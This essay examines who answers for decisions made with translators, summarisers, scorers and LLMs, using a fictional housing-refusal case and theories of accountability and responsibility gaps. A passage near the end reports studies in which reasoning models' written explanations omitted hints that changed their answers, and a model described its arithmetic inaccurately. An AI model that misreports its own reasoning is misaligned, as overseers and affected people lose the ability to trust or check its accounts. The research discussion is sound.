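# Outsourcing judgement to automated language systems, and who answers for the result

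## What is handed over, and what does it mean to be accountable?

An automated language system is software that translates, transcribes, summarises, classifies, scores or writes language. The term covers decades-old essay-scoring engines as well as large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text and produce an answer piece by piece. Hospitals, courts, banks and public-service desks now use LLMs, as Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues note in *LAAF* (2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for these models. The output often becomes part of a decision about a particular person.

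Suppose a woman writes to her city council in Portuguese to apply for emergency housing. One program translates her letter, an LLM condenses the letter and its attachments to half a page, a scoring program rates the urgency of her case, and an LLM drafts a refusal, which an official signs. When she calls to ask why, the official looks at the screen and says the system produced the result. That may be true, but it only tells her what caused the refusal, and it leaves her with nobody to argue with. She was asking for a reason, meaning a consideration about her case that a person weighed and is prepared to defend.

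### How the systems produce their output

A machine translation program learns from millions of sentences that people have translated. It translates a new sentence word by word, calculating the most probable next word given the original and the words it has already produced. Speech recognition works similarly. The program cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, turns each slice into numbers, and outputs the words that best fit both the sound and the usual patterns of the language. When the sound is unclear, those patterns have more influence on the output.

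A classifier or scorer learns from examples that people have labelled, such as essays with their marks. Older systems count features of the text, such as sentence length, rare words and spelling errors, while newer ones learn their own numerical representation of it. Both produce a number, and somebody has to set a cut-off before it can be used to make a decision. Choosing the cut-off means trading false alarms against missed cases. Chaturvedi and colleagues, writing about cut-offs for flagging an LLM's errors, treat that choice as a matter of accountability as well as technique. The same applies to the cut-off for the council's urgency score.

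An LLM first learns to predict the next piece of a text by training on an enormous collection. Further training with example answers and human ratings makes it more likely to produce answers that people prefer. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, the software picks one with a controlled amount of randomness, and the process repeats. This same process can translate, summarise, score and draft text.

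Nothing in that cycle guarantees that a well-formed sentence is true. A database with no matching record returns nothing, but an LLM that lacks the necessary information will usually still return a paragraph. Assistants do hedge and decline, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, but the tone of an answer is not a reliable guide to whether anything supports it. Researchers call unsupported statements hallucinations, and the review cites two mathematical results about them. One shows that a model whose probabilities match its training data must hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appear in the data only once. The other shows that every computable LLM must hallucinate on some inputs. Hallucination rates have still fallen from one release to the next, and neither result makes safeguards pointless, but the results do make it unwise for an organisation to wait for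 the problem to disappear.

Automated checks can miss a model's errors. Software can ask a model the same question ten times and compare the answers. If seven runs give one answer, two give another and one gives a third, the disagreement is a warning. But a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times passes the check. Comparing answers with trusted documents can catch some of those errors, if the organisation has documents that cover the point. These gaps matter for accountability because nobody can explain or correct an error they have no way of noticing.

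A decision can also be correct even if the reasons given for it are not the ones that produced it. The council's refusal might be correct under its rules, but if the official then asks the LLM to explain it, the model will generate an explanation by the same piece-by-piece process, and nothing ensures that this text describes the computation behind the refusal. Some systems have this mismatch by design, because a separate scoring program decides the outcome and the LLM writes the reasons afterwards.

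### Judgement inside the linguistic tasks

Automated language systems perform linguistic tasks (translate, transcribe, summarise, draft) and evaluative ones (score, rank, accept, refuse). Evaluative outputs look like judgements, which here means conclusions reached by weighing the particulars of a case, and for which someone can ask reasons. Linguistic outputs look clerical, but in the council's case the linguistic tasks have already changed much of the applicant's story before the scoring program runs.

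Portuguese often leaves out the subject of a verb. "Disse que ia sair de casa" can mean "I said I was going to leave home" or "he said he was going to leave home", because the verb forms are the same for both. English needs a subject, so the program supplies one. It may matter a great deal to a housing office whether the applicant left by choice or her partner walked out. A human translator would look for clues elsewhere in the letter, or add a note that the sentence is ambiguous. A program may also choose the right subject from context, but an official who sees only the English can't tell that the original was ambiguous.

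Summaries involve even more selection. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a method for finding omissions in LLM summaries of hospital stays. The method treats whether a sentence from the record appears in the summary and whether it belongs there as separate questions. Comparing the two texts is enough to answer the first. To answer the second, the method estimates the probability that a clinician would have included the sentence. It learns to do this from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past, so it relies on their judgement about what belongs.

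*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what LLMs treat as important by having them write summaries at fixed lengths and checking which questions about the original a reader could still answer from them. The models' priorities were highly consistent and largely compatible from one model to another, but they only weakly matched people's views of what is important.

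Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how such selection affects a decision. They took 300 management commentaries from the quarterly filings of large US companies and had an LLM cut each to about 4% of its length. Two other AI models then rated each company's outlook as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the full text and once from the summary. The top rating changed in 31.5% of filings. When the models rated the full text a second time, it changed in 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the difference. The direction of the shift depended on which model wrote the summary, which suggests that models differ more in what they prioritise than the work on salience implies.

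The summaries were fluent and factually plausible, but what they omitted was mostly the caveats and comparisons a reader needs to interpret a headline figure. These made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% in the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context to summaries that had flipped a rating, the original rating came back in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. Instructing the summariser to keep such context lowered the flip rate from 31.5% to 21.2%. Whoever writes that instruction is therefore shaping decisions, probably without thinking of it that way.

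AI models made the decisions in this experiment. A human reader with doubts can always open the original file, but people may not do so often because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough.

### Bovens's definition of accountability

The housing applicant wants somebody to be accountable, but people use that word for almost anything they approve of in public life. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough for an investigator to check whether a given official or agency is subject to accountability at all. His paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions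 and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The actor can be a person or an organisation, so here it could be the official who signed, the head of the housing service, or the council as a whole. The software cannot be the actor. It can output an explanation on request, but it has no obligation to anyone and nothing to lose.

The forum has to be a specific person or body, such as a superior, a journalist, a court, an audit office or a parliament. It need not be the actor's boss, and courts usually are not. The applicant can ask questions and reach a verdict, but she has little power to impose consequences, so in practice she needs a tribunal or an ombudsman.

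For Bovens, explanation requires the actor to be obliged, even if only informally, to come forward and justify the conduct to that forum. Releasing information or publicising the conduct generally is not enough. The forum must then be able to question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. "The system produced it" fails at this stage because the forum can ask why the council relied on the system in this case, and the official has no answer.

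After questioning the actor, the forum gives a verdict, which may be favourable, and consequences may follow. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability, since some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being called to account from volunteering information. Only the possibility is required, so an actor whom the forum clears has still been accountable. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but often secure redress, and because forums sometimes reward actors. Consequences can include a fine, disciplinary action, a ruined reputation or a reversed decision, and someone other than the forum may impose them.

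The definition excludes some practices that are often substituted for accountability. A council that publishes its scoring formula is being transparent and makes a forum's work easier, but publication alone does not subject it to scrutiny by anyone in particular. Consulting residents before buying the software is a good idea, but it also falls outside the definition because accountability concerns past conduct. Chaturvedi and colleagues make a similar point about explainability, the technical effort to show how a model reached its output. They call explainability without a forum "description without judgement".

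Several of these relationships can exist at once. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists developers, manufacturers, deployers and users of AI systems among the possible actors. Each may have to explain matters such as the data, the intended use or the likely malfunctions to a court, a supervisor or an auditor. The provider, which develops the system, can explain how it tested the translation program on Portuguese. Only the council, as the deployer using the system in its own work, can explain why it let the program handle housing applications. In the practical sense, an accountability gap exists when nobody explains a decision, corrects it or pays compensation for it.

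### Moral responsibility, answerability and liability

Suppose the translation went wrong. The letter said the partner was going to leave home, but the English version said the applicant was. The council refused her on the grounds that she had made herself homeless, and she spent two months in a hostel.

Moral responsibility concerns whether anyone deserves blame for this. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) ties it to what a person knew, what they controlled and whether they acted appropriately. The official reads no Portuguese, had a few minutes for the file and saw no warning, so the case for blame is weak. It is much stronger against a manager who knew that the program made mistakes with missing subjects and put it into service anyway. Some philosophers think that with certain machines nobody will meet the conditions for blame, which they call a responsibility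 gap.

Answerability is the duty to give reasons, and it can fall on someone who has done nothing blameworthy. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adopts an account in which a person is answerable if others can intelligibly ask for the reasons that justify what she did, and she can be blamed only if her answer fails. The official signed the refusal and so owes the applicant an answer. An honest answer would be "I relied on the translation, and I had no way to check it." The applicant would then know to turn to whoever decided that officials should work that way.

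Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Depending on local law, the council might owe the applicant money even if no individual was at fault, or owe nothing even if the manager behaved badly.

Writers define liability and answerability in different ways. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes the political scientist Jonathan Koppell, for whom liability covers any consequences "attached to performance", which would include a lost bonus. The legal sense is narrower and easier to apply. The paper also quotes the public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, who describes answerability as the expectation that one will "respond to calls for giving an account upon demand". An official who says that the system produced the result has arguably responded to such a call, but she has not given a reason that justifies the result, which is what matters to the applicant.

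### Early warnings

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's own sentences back into questions. Berry, in *The Limits of Computation*, recounts how startled Weizenbaum was by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) discussed the large systems on which the US government and military relied. Teams had built them over years as patchworks of programming techniques, with no explicit underlying theory, and most of the programmers had left by the time officials used them. Disagreeing with Mathlab, a mathematics program of the day, meant disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory, but these systems had no such theory to dispute. "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says,'"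 he wrote. When his father used to end arguments with "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and object.

Weizenbaum also accuses policy makers of having abdicated responsibility, which is an act others can ask them to explain, and he insists that computer scientists are responsible for their actions like everyone else. So he does not seem to think that responsibility has really vanished, although the earlier sentence suggests this when taken alone.

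Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) set judgement against calculation. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, the book distinguishes deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, from choosing, which draws on judgement and takes in things like emotion. Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions and might get some of them right, but wrote, in a passage Berry quotes, that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Greater accuracy does not weaken this objection, because it concerns the basis of a decision and would apply even to a correct one.

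Buchanan (1976), a computer scientist at Stanford, was not persuaded. His *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* noted that people sometimes want anonymous treatment, as in voting, and he thought the real danger was poor managers. In his view, a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and stays able and willing to override them, and a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its reasoning. This reply is sensible for the programs he had in mind but fits LLMs less well. The council official cannot trace the reasoning from the letter to the refusal and can only ask for more text, so by Buchanan's test she cannot yet use the system competently.

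The most familiar warning, that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable", has a poorly documented origin. It appears on a slide supposedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, collected what people know about the slide. Someone apparently found the page among their father's work documents, and the image seems to have first appeared on Twitter in February 2017. The person who posted it later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archive searched for the presentation several times and could not find it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's own website, attributes the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but the image had been circulating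 for almost eight years by then, so the attribution adds little evidence. The slide may well be genuine, but the only evidence for its date is the word of the person who posted it.

The slide's argument needs an extra premise, that whoever makes a management decision must be accountable for it. With that premise, the argument is consistent with Bovens's account, under which a computer cannot be the actor because it has nothing to lose. But the rule is easy to satisfy on paper. An official signed the council's refusal, so formally no computer made the decision.

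## How does responsibility move away from people?

The housing case and the details added to it here are fictional. Tracing the refusal back through the four programs shows how little anyone can say about why it happened.

The translation program turned "he was going to leave home" into "I was going to leave home". The provider can describe the program's training data and its test results for Portuguese, but nobody there saw the letter. A manager at the council can explain that it bought the program mostly because human translators cost more and took nine days. Neither can give a reason for the "I", except that it was the more probable word.

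The LLM then cut the letter and its attachments to half a page and left out a doctor's note about the applicant's asthma. A consultant had written the instruction to give the main facts in 200 words. He can defend the word limit, but he never decided that asthma was a minor fact. The scoring program gave the case 58 points out of 100, and the council refuses anything below 60. A project team, half of which has since left, chose that cut-off two years ago because it let through about as many cases as there were free flats. Another LLM drafted a letter refusing the application on the grounds that the applicant had made herself homeless, and the official signed it after seven minutes.

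Only one person handled the applicant's case, and that person knows little about the programs. The people who understand the programs know nothing about her. Several people can defend a general choice, such as the choice of a supplier or a cut-off, but they can't give her the reason she called to ask for, because nobody weighed her circumstances.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist then at Princeton, analysed the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or everybody together, and Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means. He preferred to keep asking what each person caused and whether that person could have acted differently.

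Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the excuses that make it hard to hold people responsible. The official could say that if she had not signed the letter, a colleague would have. But if that excuse works for her, it works for every colleague, and nobody is responsible for the letter. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it. The signature passes that test, though the official still has the excuse that she could not read the original.

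The manager's position is weaker. Thompson holds an executive responsible for a mistake he did not specifically foresee if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Even without foreseeing this letter, the manager could have known that a translation program would sometimes get a Portuguese verb wrong. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It is hard to say who caused "unfair treatment of homeless people", but much easier to say who designed a process in which no Portuguese speaker checks a letter before a refusal.

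He concedes that this has limits. Investigators can assign all the individual blame and still find that the harm is greater than the faults combined. A tight word limit and an out-of-date cut-off are minor failings, but two months in a hostel is a serious harm.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated the list for machine learning.

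Machine learning increases the number of people involved because developers now reuse whole trained models as well as pieces of code. The council's summariser might be a small firm's product built on a large company's LLM, which hundreds of people trained for general use. If the summariser omits medical notes, the fault could lie in the LLM, the firm's adjustments or the consultant's instruction. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, though an outsider would find it very hard to do alone.

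Nissenbaum complained that programmers treated bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody had to answer. That attitude is more plausible for machine learning, where some error is part of the method. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. Its engineers could respond to any missed tumour by pointing out that the program is performing as promised. This is true of the program as a whole, but it doesn't tell the patient why people chose to accept a 6% error rate and not to arrange a second check.

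Scapegoating the computer works because people tend to stop looking once they have found one cause. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Mathematics can also be used to deflect blame. Northpointe developed COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. According to Cooper and colleagues, the company responded to evidence of racial bias in the scores by saying that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one by which the bias did not show up. The definitions are indeed incompatible, but that means Northpointe has to choose between them, and people can ask it to defend its choice.

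Ownership without liability means that companies hold strong rights over their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does. If the council asks its supplier why the asthma note disappeared, the supplier may cite trade secrets and a contract that excludes liability. The contract may also require the customer to check every output, which returns responsibility to the official who has seven minutes. Cooper and colleagues call this using the human user as a scapegoat and cite Tesla's driver-assistance system as an example.

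Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to how companies produce software, how institutions adopt it, and the mystique around it, rather than to anything inherent in software.

### Agency laundering

So far nobody at the council has tried to hide anything. Now suppose the head of housing has too few flats and wants to accept fewer people without announcing a stricter policy. He raises the cut-off from 60 to 70 and tells rejected applicants that an objective assessment found their cases insufficiently urgent.

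This is agency laundering, which means hiding one's own responsibility by letting a technology appear to have taken the decision. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), set five conditions for it, and the head of housing meets them all:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity. He is in charge of emergency housing.
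2. The agent ensures that another process, person or entity has some causal role in that area. He has the scoring program sort the cases.
3. The agent attributes morally relevant qualities to what it does, such as neutrality or reliability. He calls the assessment objective.
4. The agent thereby obscures the extent of his own causal role. Applicants hear about a score but not about the new cut-off.
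5. As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for events he is responsible for. He never has to defend his decision to accept fewer people.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. In the paper's example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, appoints a committee that she knows will abolish it, and then says the committee decided. Another head expects the same vote but appoints the committee because she believes in democratic decisions. She has to account only for the appointment, and she can do so honestly. Likewise, a head of housing who announced the higher cut-off and said the council was short of flats would cause the same refusals without laundering.

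Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, apply the test to Houston's school district, which used a program called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of students' progress. But measuring a student's progress doesn't show how much the teacher contributed to it, and the American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on students' test scores. The district told teachers they had lost their jobs for being ineffective, although EVAAS was poor evidence of that.

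Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, where the judge had seen a COMPAS score. The judge gave his own reasons for the sentence, and the state's supreme court made this a condition of using the scores. They therefore find no laundering, though they admit that the judge may have been looking for reasons to support a conclusion the score had already suggested. This is hard to rule out whenever a person sees the machine's answer first.

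### Accountability sinks

Dan Davies, a former banking regulator, is interested in what happens when people try to object to a decision that affects them. In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), an interview about his book *The Unaccountability Machine*, he defines an accountability sink as an arrangement that produces a decision with no identifiable human owner. According to a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, the sink must stop the affected person's feedback from influencing the system.

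When the housing applicant calls, the official can read out the refusal and send her a form. The form has boxes for a change of address and a change of income, but none for a mistranslation. The official writes "outcome explained" in the file and closes it. If forty Portuguese speakers call that month with the same problem, the manager sees only a chart of how quickly the office answered the phone. The applicants get no remedy, and the council loses the information it would need to find the fault.

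Davies set out to write a book about how terrible this was, but changed his mind after about a year. A modern economy can't function if individuals take every decision personally, and people often want decision-makers to follow a written policy instead of their own preferences, as in his example of a judge. He argues that organisations need to restore the feedback link more than accountability as such. A judge who applies a rule she did not write is still subject to feedback, because the losing party can appeal and a legislature can change the rule. The council could likewise keep its scoring program and let complaints about it reach someone with the power to change it.

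The book also contains what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, quoted in A Working Library, under which people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This is a good guide to whom the applicant should talk to, but it is too strict as a general law, because the official still owes the applicant an honest answer even though she can't change the score.

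### Moral crumple zones

Suppose a local newspaper reports the case, and the council announces that an official failed to check a translation, sends her on a course and keeps the program. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

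Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that should have stayed on, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about a recurring blockage in the pipes and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

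Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew failed to understand what was happening. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes. Elish points to research showing that pilots lose skills and awareness as automation does more of the flying, and that people are bad at taking control suddenly in an emergency. US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft.

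Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her work shows that this pattern occurs but not how common it is. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. By then, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer. A housing office's errors, like the Therac-25's, come to light slowly and without a dramatic event. But unlike the technicians who ran that machine, the official has put her name on each decision, which makes her very easy to blame.

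Blaming a person, as in a moral crumple zone, and making a scapegoat of the computer are equally convenient for the manager who chose the program and set the workload. Rubel and colleagues note that an organisation can launder its agency through a human in the loop just as well as through software.

### Cheap decisions and expensive disputes

The official had seven minutes because the council had bought the programs to handle more cases. According to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, one more automated output costs almost nothing, but examining a disputed case still takes a person's time and attention, even when an organisation made the original decisions in bulk.

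In a hypothetical example, the official spent 35 minutes on each application before automation and decided 12 in a seven-hour day. With the programs, she spends seven minutes on each and decides 60. In both cases, 5% of applicants dispute the result, and investigating a dispute properly takes three hours because somebody has to find a Portuguese speaker and reread the whole file. Disputes used to require just under two hours of investigation a day. They now require nine, which is more than the official's entire working day, even though the programs are no less accurate than she was. Unless the council hires someone to investigate, it has to leave disputes waiting, examine them superficially, or make complaining harder.

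A Stanford Law School article uses the term accountability elasticity for how far an organisation's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct errors grows as its operations grow. In the article's example, operations grew fivefold and that capacity did not grow at all. Its main real case is Cigna, a US health insurer whose doctors reportedly used a system called PXDX to reject claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. A doctor formally made each decision but could not have read the patient's file in that time. The letters to patients were vague, and anyone who objected had to go through an appeal process.

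The article is an argument with examples and does not measure how elastic organisations are in practice. Disputing a decision could also take less effort. An LLM could compare the Portuguese letter with the translation in seconds and flag the doubtful verb for a human translator. The council would have to spend some of its savings on this check, though it bought the programs to process applications.

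### Reasons written by a machine

Law or custom usually requires reasons for a refusal, and these used to take time to write. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, the legal scholars Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) consider what happens when an LLM writes those reasons. The US Social Security Administration already uses software that searches disability claims for the names of very serious diseases, so that staff can deal with those claims first. Pasquale and Malgieri imagine a more ambitious system that scores a whole claim by how closely it resembles past successful ones.

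In their example, a claimant needs 100 points to qualify. She would lose 50 points for being able to walk, but she can manage only 300 feet with a walker, so she loses 25. Anyone can follow this rule. A program trained on a huge number of past cases would deduct 20 points in some circumstances and 30 in others, with exceptions to the exceptions, until nobody could describe the rule in words. An agency could then give the result to an LLM trained on past decisions and ask it to write an opinion in the usual style.

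Pasquale and Malgieri object that such an opinion would fit the outcome without revealing what led to it. They add that a judge who has to write out her reasons sometimes discovers that they don't work and changes her mind. A judge who receives the text ready-made loses that opportunity. Their main objection doesn't depend on another part of their case, the claim that LLMs merely predict words and can't apply law to facts, which looks dated now. The same problem would arise if a brilliant lawyer wrote the reasons for a decision she had no part in, without knowing how it was reached.

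The housing applicant's refusal letter gives leaving home voluntarily as the ground. Her score may have been low because of the mistranslated verb or the missing asthma note. The LLM that drafted the letter received the summary and the word "refuse", so it produced a ground that fitted. She could prove that her partner was the one who left and still have a score of 58.

An LLM that both decides and explains may not be safer, because its explanation can leave out something that changed its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned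 it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model is now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse. Still, the results show that a fluent and sensible explanation is weak evidence of how a model produced its answer.

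A council can get better evidence by changing the input and running the scoring program again. If it corrects the verb and gets 71, the verb affected the score, but someone must still argue that it should. People also invent reasons after the fact, so who or what wrote a text can't be the whole issue. An official who checked the LLM's draft against the full file, agreed with it and was prepared to defend it would have made its reasons her own. The official in the example had no time to do that.

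Pasquale and Malgieri would let automated scoring grant benefits but never deny a minimally plausible claim. They cite a study of about a million US disability claims in which 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people probably waited for money they were due. Wrongly granting a benefit costs public money, but no claimant needs a refusal explained.

### Evasion and diffusion

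The head of housing who secretly rationed flats and the project team that set an outdated cut-off both left applicants with a refusal and nobody to argue with. Most writers on these mechanisms allow for both deliberate and accidental cases. Cooper and colleagues write that people can direct blame away from themselves strategically or inadvertently, and Elish says that operators become crumple zones "accidentally or intentionally". Rubel and colleagues leave open whether agency laundering has to be deliberate. Their definition does not require intent, but the word "laundering" suggests it, and accusing the project team of laundering would be unfair.

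If the head of housing is deliberately evading responsibility, someone needs the power to demand documents, question him and impose a penalty. More procedure may only help him, since each new committee gives him someone else to blame. Experiments on delegation offer evidence on how readily people use machines to evade responsibility, and the dispute over cancelled US humanities grants raised the question of whether this works in court.

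Where nobody intended to diffuse responsibility, a search for a culprit is likely to end with the official who signed. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's design, with enough independence and knowledge to find faults and a duty to correct them or recommend corrections. He acknowledges the irony that this involves even more people. However, everyone would then know who should have noticed a fault like the missing box on the complaint form. Cooper and colleagues also recommend strict liability, which makes whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pay for it without proof of fault. That would compensate the applicant in either case, but it would not get her an explanation of the decision.

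Diffusion of responsibility can also turn into evasion. The manager who bought the translation program may not have known that it makes mistakes with Portuguese verbs. Once a complaint has reached him and he has the power to act on it, he can no longer plead ignorance, and every later refusal based on the same mistake is partly his decision. A manager who understands this has a motive to leave the complaint form as it is, so that complaints don't reach him.

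## Is there a real responsibility gap?

Most of the people behind the council's refusal have excuses, mostly poor ones. Philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap make the stronger claim that people may not need an excuse when a learning machine does harm.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer is responsible for defects and the operator for how the machine is used. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault unless the candle exploded, in which case its manufacturer is. The operating manual marks the boundary because it describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it.

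Matthias then imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay. The argument runs as follows:

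1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can neither predict nor control what it does in a particular case.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does in that case.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias doesn't argue for the fourth step. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), explain it by saying that a machine may cause an outcome but lacks the kind of agency that standard theories of responsibility require. Schmitz and Bryson, in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), argue more practically that software has nothing lasting to lose, because an operator can switch off its response to a penalty or delete its memory of one.

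The second step is the contentious one. Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. They can read a traditional program line by line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so programmers have to test it and infer what it will do. If the system also keeps learning while in use, earlier test results may no longer hold. An LLM summariser typically keeps the same numbers until the provider updates it, so it fits the middle stage better than the last, and testing it is more informative than testing the lift.

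Matthias also sets a high standard for control. He counts supervision as impossible even when it is ruled out "for economic reasons", although an organisation that finds supervision too expensive has usually chosen not to pay for it. And he dismisses statistical knowledge. A manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but he replies that this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. Thompson's standard for executives is less strict, since it depends only on whether they should have expected mistakes of that kind.

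He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still answer for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate issue. It is close to the main issue for the housing applicant, because she can complain about the decision to use the program even if nobody could have predicted the verb.

### What counts as a gap

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that strong intuitions call for and the smaller amount that the leading theories can assign to anyone. A harm that is nobody's fault isn't enough. If a storm destroys a house after everyone took reasonable precautions, the owner may want somebody to blame, but it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to be morally responsible. One of Da Silva's examples of a gap, which involved no learning machine, is a ferry that sank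 in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts failed to identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers a more exact definition with three conditions, which are together necessary and sufficient:

- Something that can act but cannot be morally responsible does a certain thing.
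- Nobody is responsible for it.
- If a human had done the same thing, that human would have been responsible.

Himmelreich's example is an autonomous drone that mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. The definition excludes storms, since a storm doesn't act, but it includes animals, which he admits is awkward.

He then argues that the drone's commander is still responsible. She had no control over this particular bombing, but she did control whether to send out a drone that might do such a thing. In Himmelreich's account, a person controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if she gave an order and would not occur if she didn't. The outcome can be a risk of harm as well as a specific harm, and he thinks control over the risk is enough for part of her responsibility. This is his main disagreement with Matthias, who requires control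 over the particular case. Himmelreich limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon. At the council, the manager had that choice, but the official did not.

These definitions treat the gap as one problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think there are at least four gaps and that Matthias described only the first. The right-hand column applies their scheme to the housing case.

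| Gap | What is missing | At the council |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Everyone who contributed to the refusal has a legitimate excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The official can't explain the score of 58, even to herself |
| Public accountability | An explanation that a public body gives to a forum | The supplier keeps the program's workings secret, so the council can't explain them to a tribunal |
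| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The manager cares about processing times and regards mistranslations as somebody else's job |

They add that a large bureaucracy can produce these gaps without any learning system. Da Silva objects that the scheme gives one name to problems with different causes and remedies. For example, a more explainable program might let the council account for its decisions in public, but there might still be nobody to blame.

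### Four ways to deny the gap

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a responsibility gap partly because they hold different theories of responsibility. Oimann and Tollon divide them into two groups. The first group thinks that facts about a person, such as her control and knowledge, settle whether she is responsible, while the second thinks that our practices of blaming, resenting and demanding answers settle it. They found writers in the first group on both sides of the debate, but nobody in the second who believed in the gap. On the second group's view, people can adapt these practices to a new machine.

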